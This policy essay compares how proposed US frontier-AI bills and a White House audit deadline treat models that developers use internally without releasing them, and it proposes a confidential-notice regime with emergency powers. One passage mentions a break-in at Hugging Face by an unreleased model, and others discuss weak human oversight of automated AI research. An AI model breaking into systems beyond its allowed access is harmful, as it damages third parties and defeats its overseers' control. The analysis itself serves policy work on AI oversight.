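Under this rule, a developer that withheld a model would lose the research benefit it keeps under other rules, so it would have little reason to withhold the model. If the country also required a licence for release, it could keep a model out of AI research as well as off the market by refusing the licence.

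The developer could comply in name only by offering the model at a price almost nobody would pay, allowing only a few customers a day, or selling a version with most of the useful abilities blocked. Anthropic's sale of one underlying model as both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how hard it would be to decide which version had to be public. Officials would also have to distinguish AI research from ordinary programming, although an engineer may do both in the same afternoon.

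A larger problem is that the rule would push dangerous models onto the market. Anthropic would have had to either release Claude Mythos Preview to everyone, including attackers, or stop using it for AI research, which might have included work on safeguards. An exemption for safety research would reduce the harm, but developers could then label ordinary research as safety research.

A milder version could let the developer give government testers and independent researchers access to the model instead of releasing it publicly. Outsiders would learn what the model could do before it helped build a successor, and criminals would not get access to it. But the public would have less time to adapt, and researchers chosen by the developer might not be very critical.

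### Three federal bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious frontier AI bills, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ a good deal in how they treat models that a company never releases.

| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, July text | SAFE AI Act, draft |
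|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Government approval | Safety framework, audits and outside assessment | Government testing and safety standards |
| Main trigger | Release | The developer's compute, revenue and spending | Internal or external deployment |
| Who checks the model or company | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Effect on a model never released | No approval needed | Most duties still apply | Testing before staff use it |

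Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. A developer would not need approval for a model it kept for its own staff. MONITOR therefore gives developers the clearest reason of the three bills to withhold a model, particularly if they expect a refusal. Its power to block dangerous models might weaken that reason, but only if the power also covered internal use.

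The FRONTIER Act passes the test for most of its duties. The July version, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, covers anyone who has started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heavier duties depend on revenue and spending over the previous three years:

- A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. It must publish and follow a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit, and report catastrophic risk from its models, including from internal use.
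- A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. It must also hire a licensed independent organisation to assess its safety practices continuously, with access to its records at any time.

The framework must cover the decision "whether to internally utilize" a model, while SB 53 covers that decision only if the use is extensive. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the transparency report is still due only when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model.

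The July version would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day. This fills the gap in the Risk Evaluation Act, because the secretary could stop a model that the company had never released. The secretary would have to know about the danger to act, and the independent organisation would have 72 hours to report it.

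However, developers have to exceed both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so a laboratory with enormous spending and no sales would be in the lowest tier. It would have to report incidents but would not need a framework, an audit or reports on internal use. Spending alone would have been a better measure. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the original FRONTIER Act "a visibility bill at heart", though one with serious penalties. Hashim and colleagues consider the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three. The revision leaves stronger state laws in place, whereas the July version would have stopped states from imposing new duties of this kind.

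The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on internal use. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and draft text on 2 December. Hashim and colleagues report that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. A company could not avoid these tests by withholding a model from customers if it still wanted its own staff to use it. It could try to describe that use as testing, but it would have to persuade the on-site evaluators.

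The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, require developers to limit how fast capabilities grow, or how much they put into developing frontier models. It could require "meaningful human oversight" as well, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. These powers cover development, so they would apply even before staff started using a model. A company might have employees approve a model's decisions without properly examining them, so CAISI would need to define oversight carefully.

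SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That could cover break-ins by unreleased models, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. But a developer worried about lawsuits might still prefer to withhold a model, because a model with millions of customers has many more chances to harm third parties than one with a few thousand users inside the company.

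The draft's main weakness is its timetable. Emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect 18 months after the bill passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. At METR's main estimate of its current pace, Anthropic would make as much progress in those 18 months as it would have made in about three years at the earlier rate.

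SAFE is also far from certain to pass. Maloy is its only Republican sponsor, though the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes her support for outside checks on companies' work before their systems "go into wide use". Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) calls it much weaker than FRONTIER and says it could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release.

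### The deadline for external auditors

The White House is also pressuring developers without waiting for Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The deadline applies to companies, not individual models, so withholding a model would not avoid it.

The White House task force's audit deadline probably has little legal force. A task force can't impose new duties on private companies without statutory authority, and Hashim and colleagues mention none. The June executive order, whose review is voluntary, doesn't appear to provide a basis for such a duty either. Six large developers had already accepted independent audits in their voluntary commitment in September, and the deadline may mainly set a date for fulfilling it. A developer that ignored the deadline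 would be more likely to anger the government than to be fined, although the June export-control order against Anthropic showed that the government's displeasure can be expensive.

Even a company that meets the deadline could limit what its auditor sees. An auditor who examined only released models would learn little about the unreleased model that staff were using to build the next one.

### Combining release triggers with lighter duties on internal use

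Rules triggered by release are easier to enforce because release is easy to observe. To enforce a rule on internal use, an official has to find out what employees are doing with a model that may not have a public name. Governments have few people with the technical knowledge to do that well.

Release is also when criminals can first misuse a model, so it makes sense to require safeguards against misuse then. And release rules don't affect most research. A company may train dozens of experimental models and discard nearly all of them, and writing a public report on each would be wasteful.

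These are good reasons to keep release triggers for the risks that release creates, but they don't justify leaving internal use without any rules. Some recent proposals would add fairly light ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation published a framework in October that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act that would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems research and develop later models by themselves.

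Others want more than disclosure. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked for mandatory independent audits and closer examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally".

Duties on internal use also weaken the incentive to withhold, because only the part of the cost that depends on release can affect the decision. In the earlier example, a release rule that cost $20 million led the developer to withhold its model if exclusive use was worth between $496 million and $500 million a month. If the developer had to do $15 million of that work anyway once its staff began using the model, only $5 million would depend on release, and the range would shrink to between $499 million and $500 million.

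A combined law could therefore require a short confidential notice when staff begin to rely on a frontier model, with the model's name, its main abilities and what it may do without approval. The developer would update the notice every few months and, when it released the model, publish a full report with evidence of safeguards against misuse. Officials would know from the notice which models to ask about, the information they most often lack now. The notice would take researchers perhaps a few days' work per model.

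A notice can't stop a dangerous model, so the law would also need an emergency power, like the one in FRONTIER, over internal use. Officials should probably have to meet a high standard before using it, because if a routine notice could easily lead to a suspension, developers would have a strong reason to keep calling their internal use a test.
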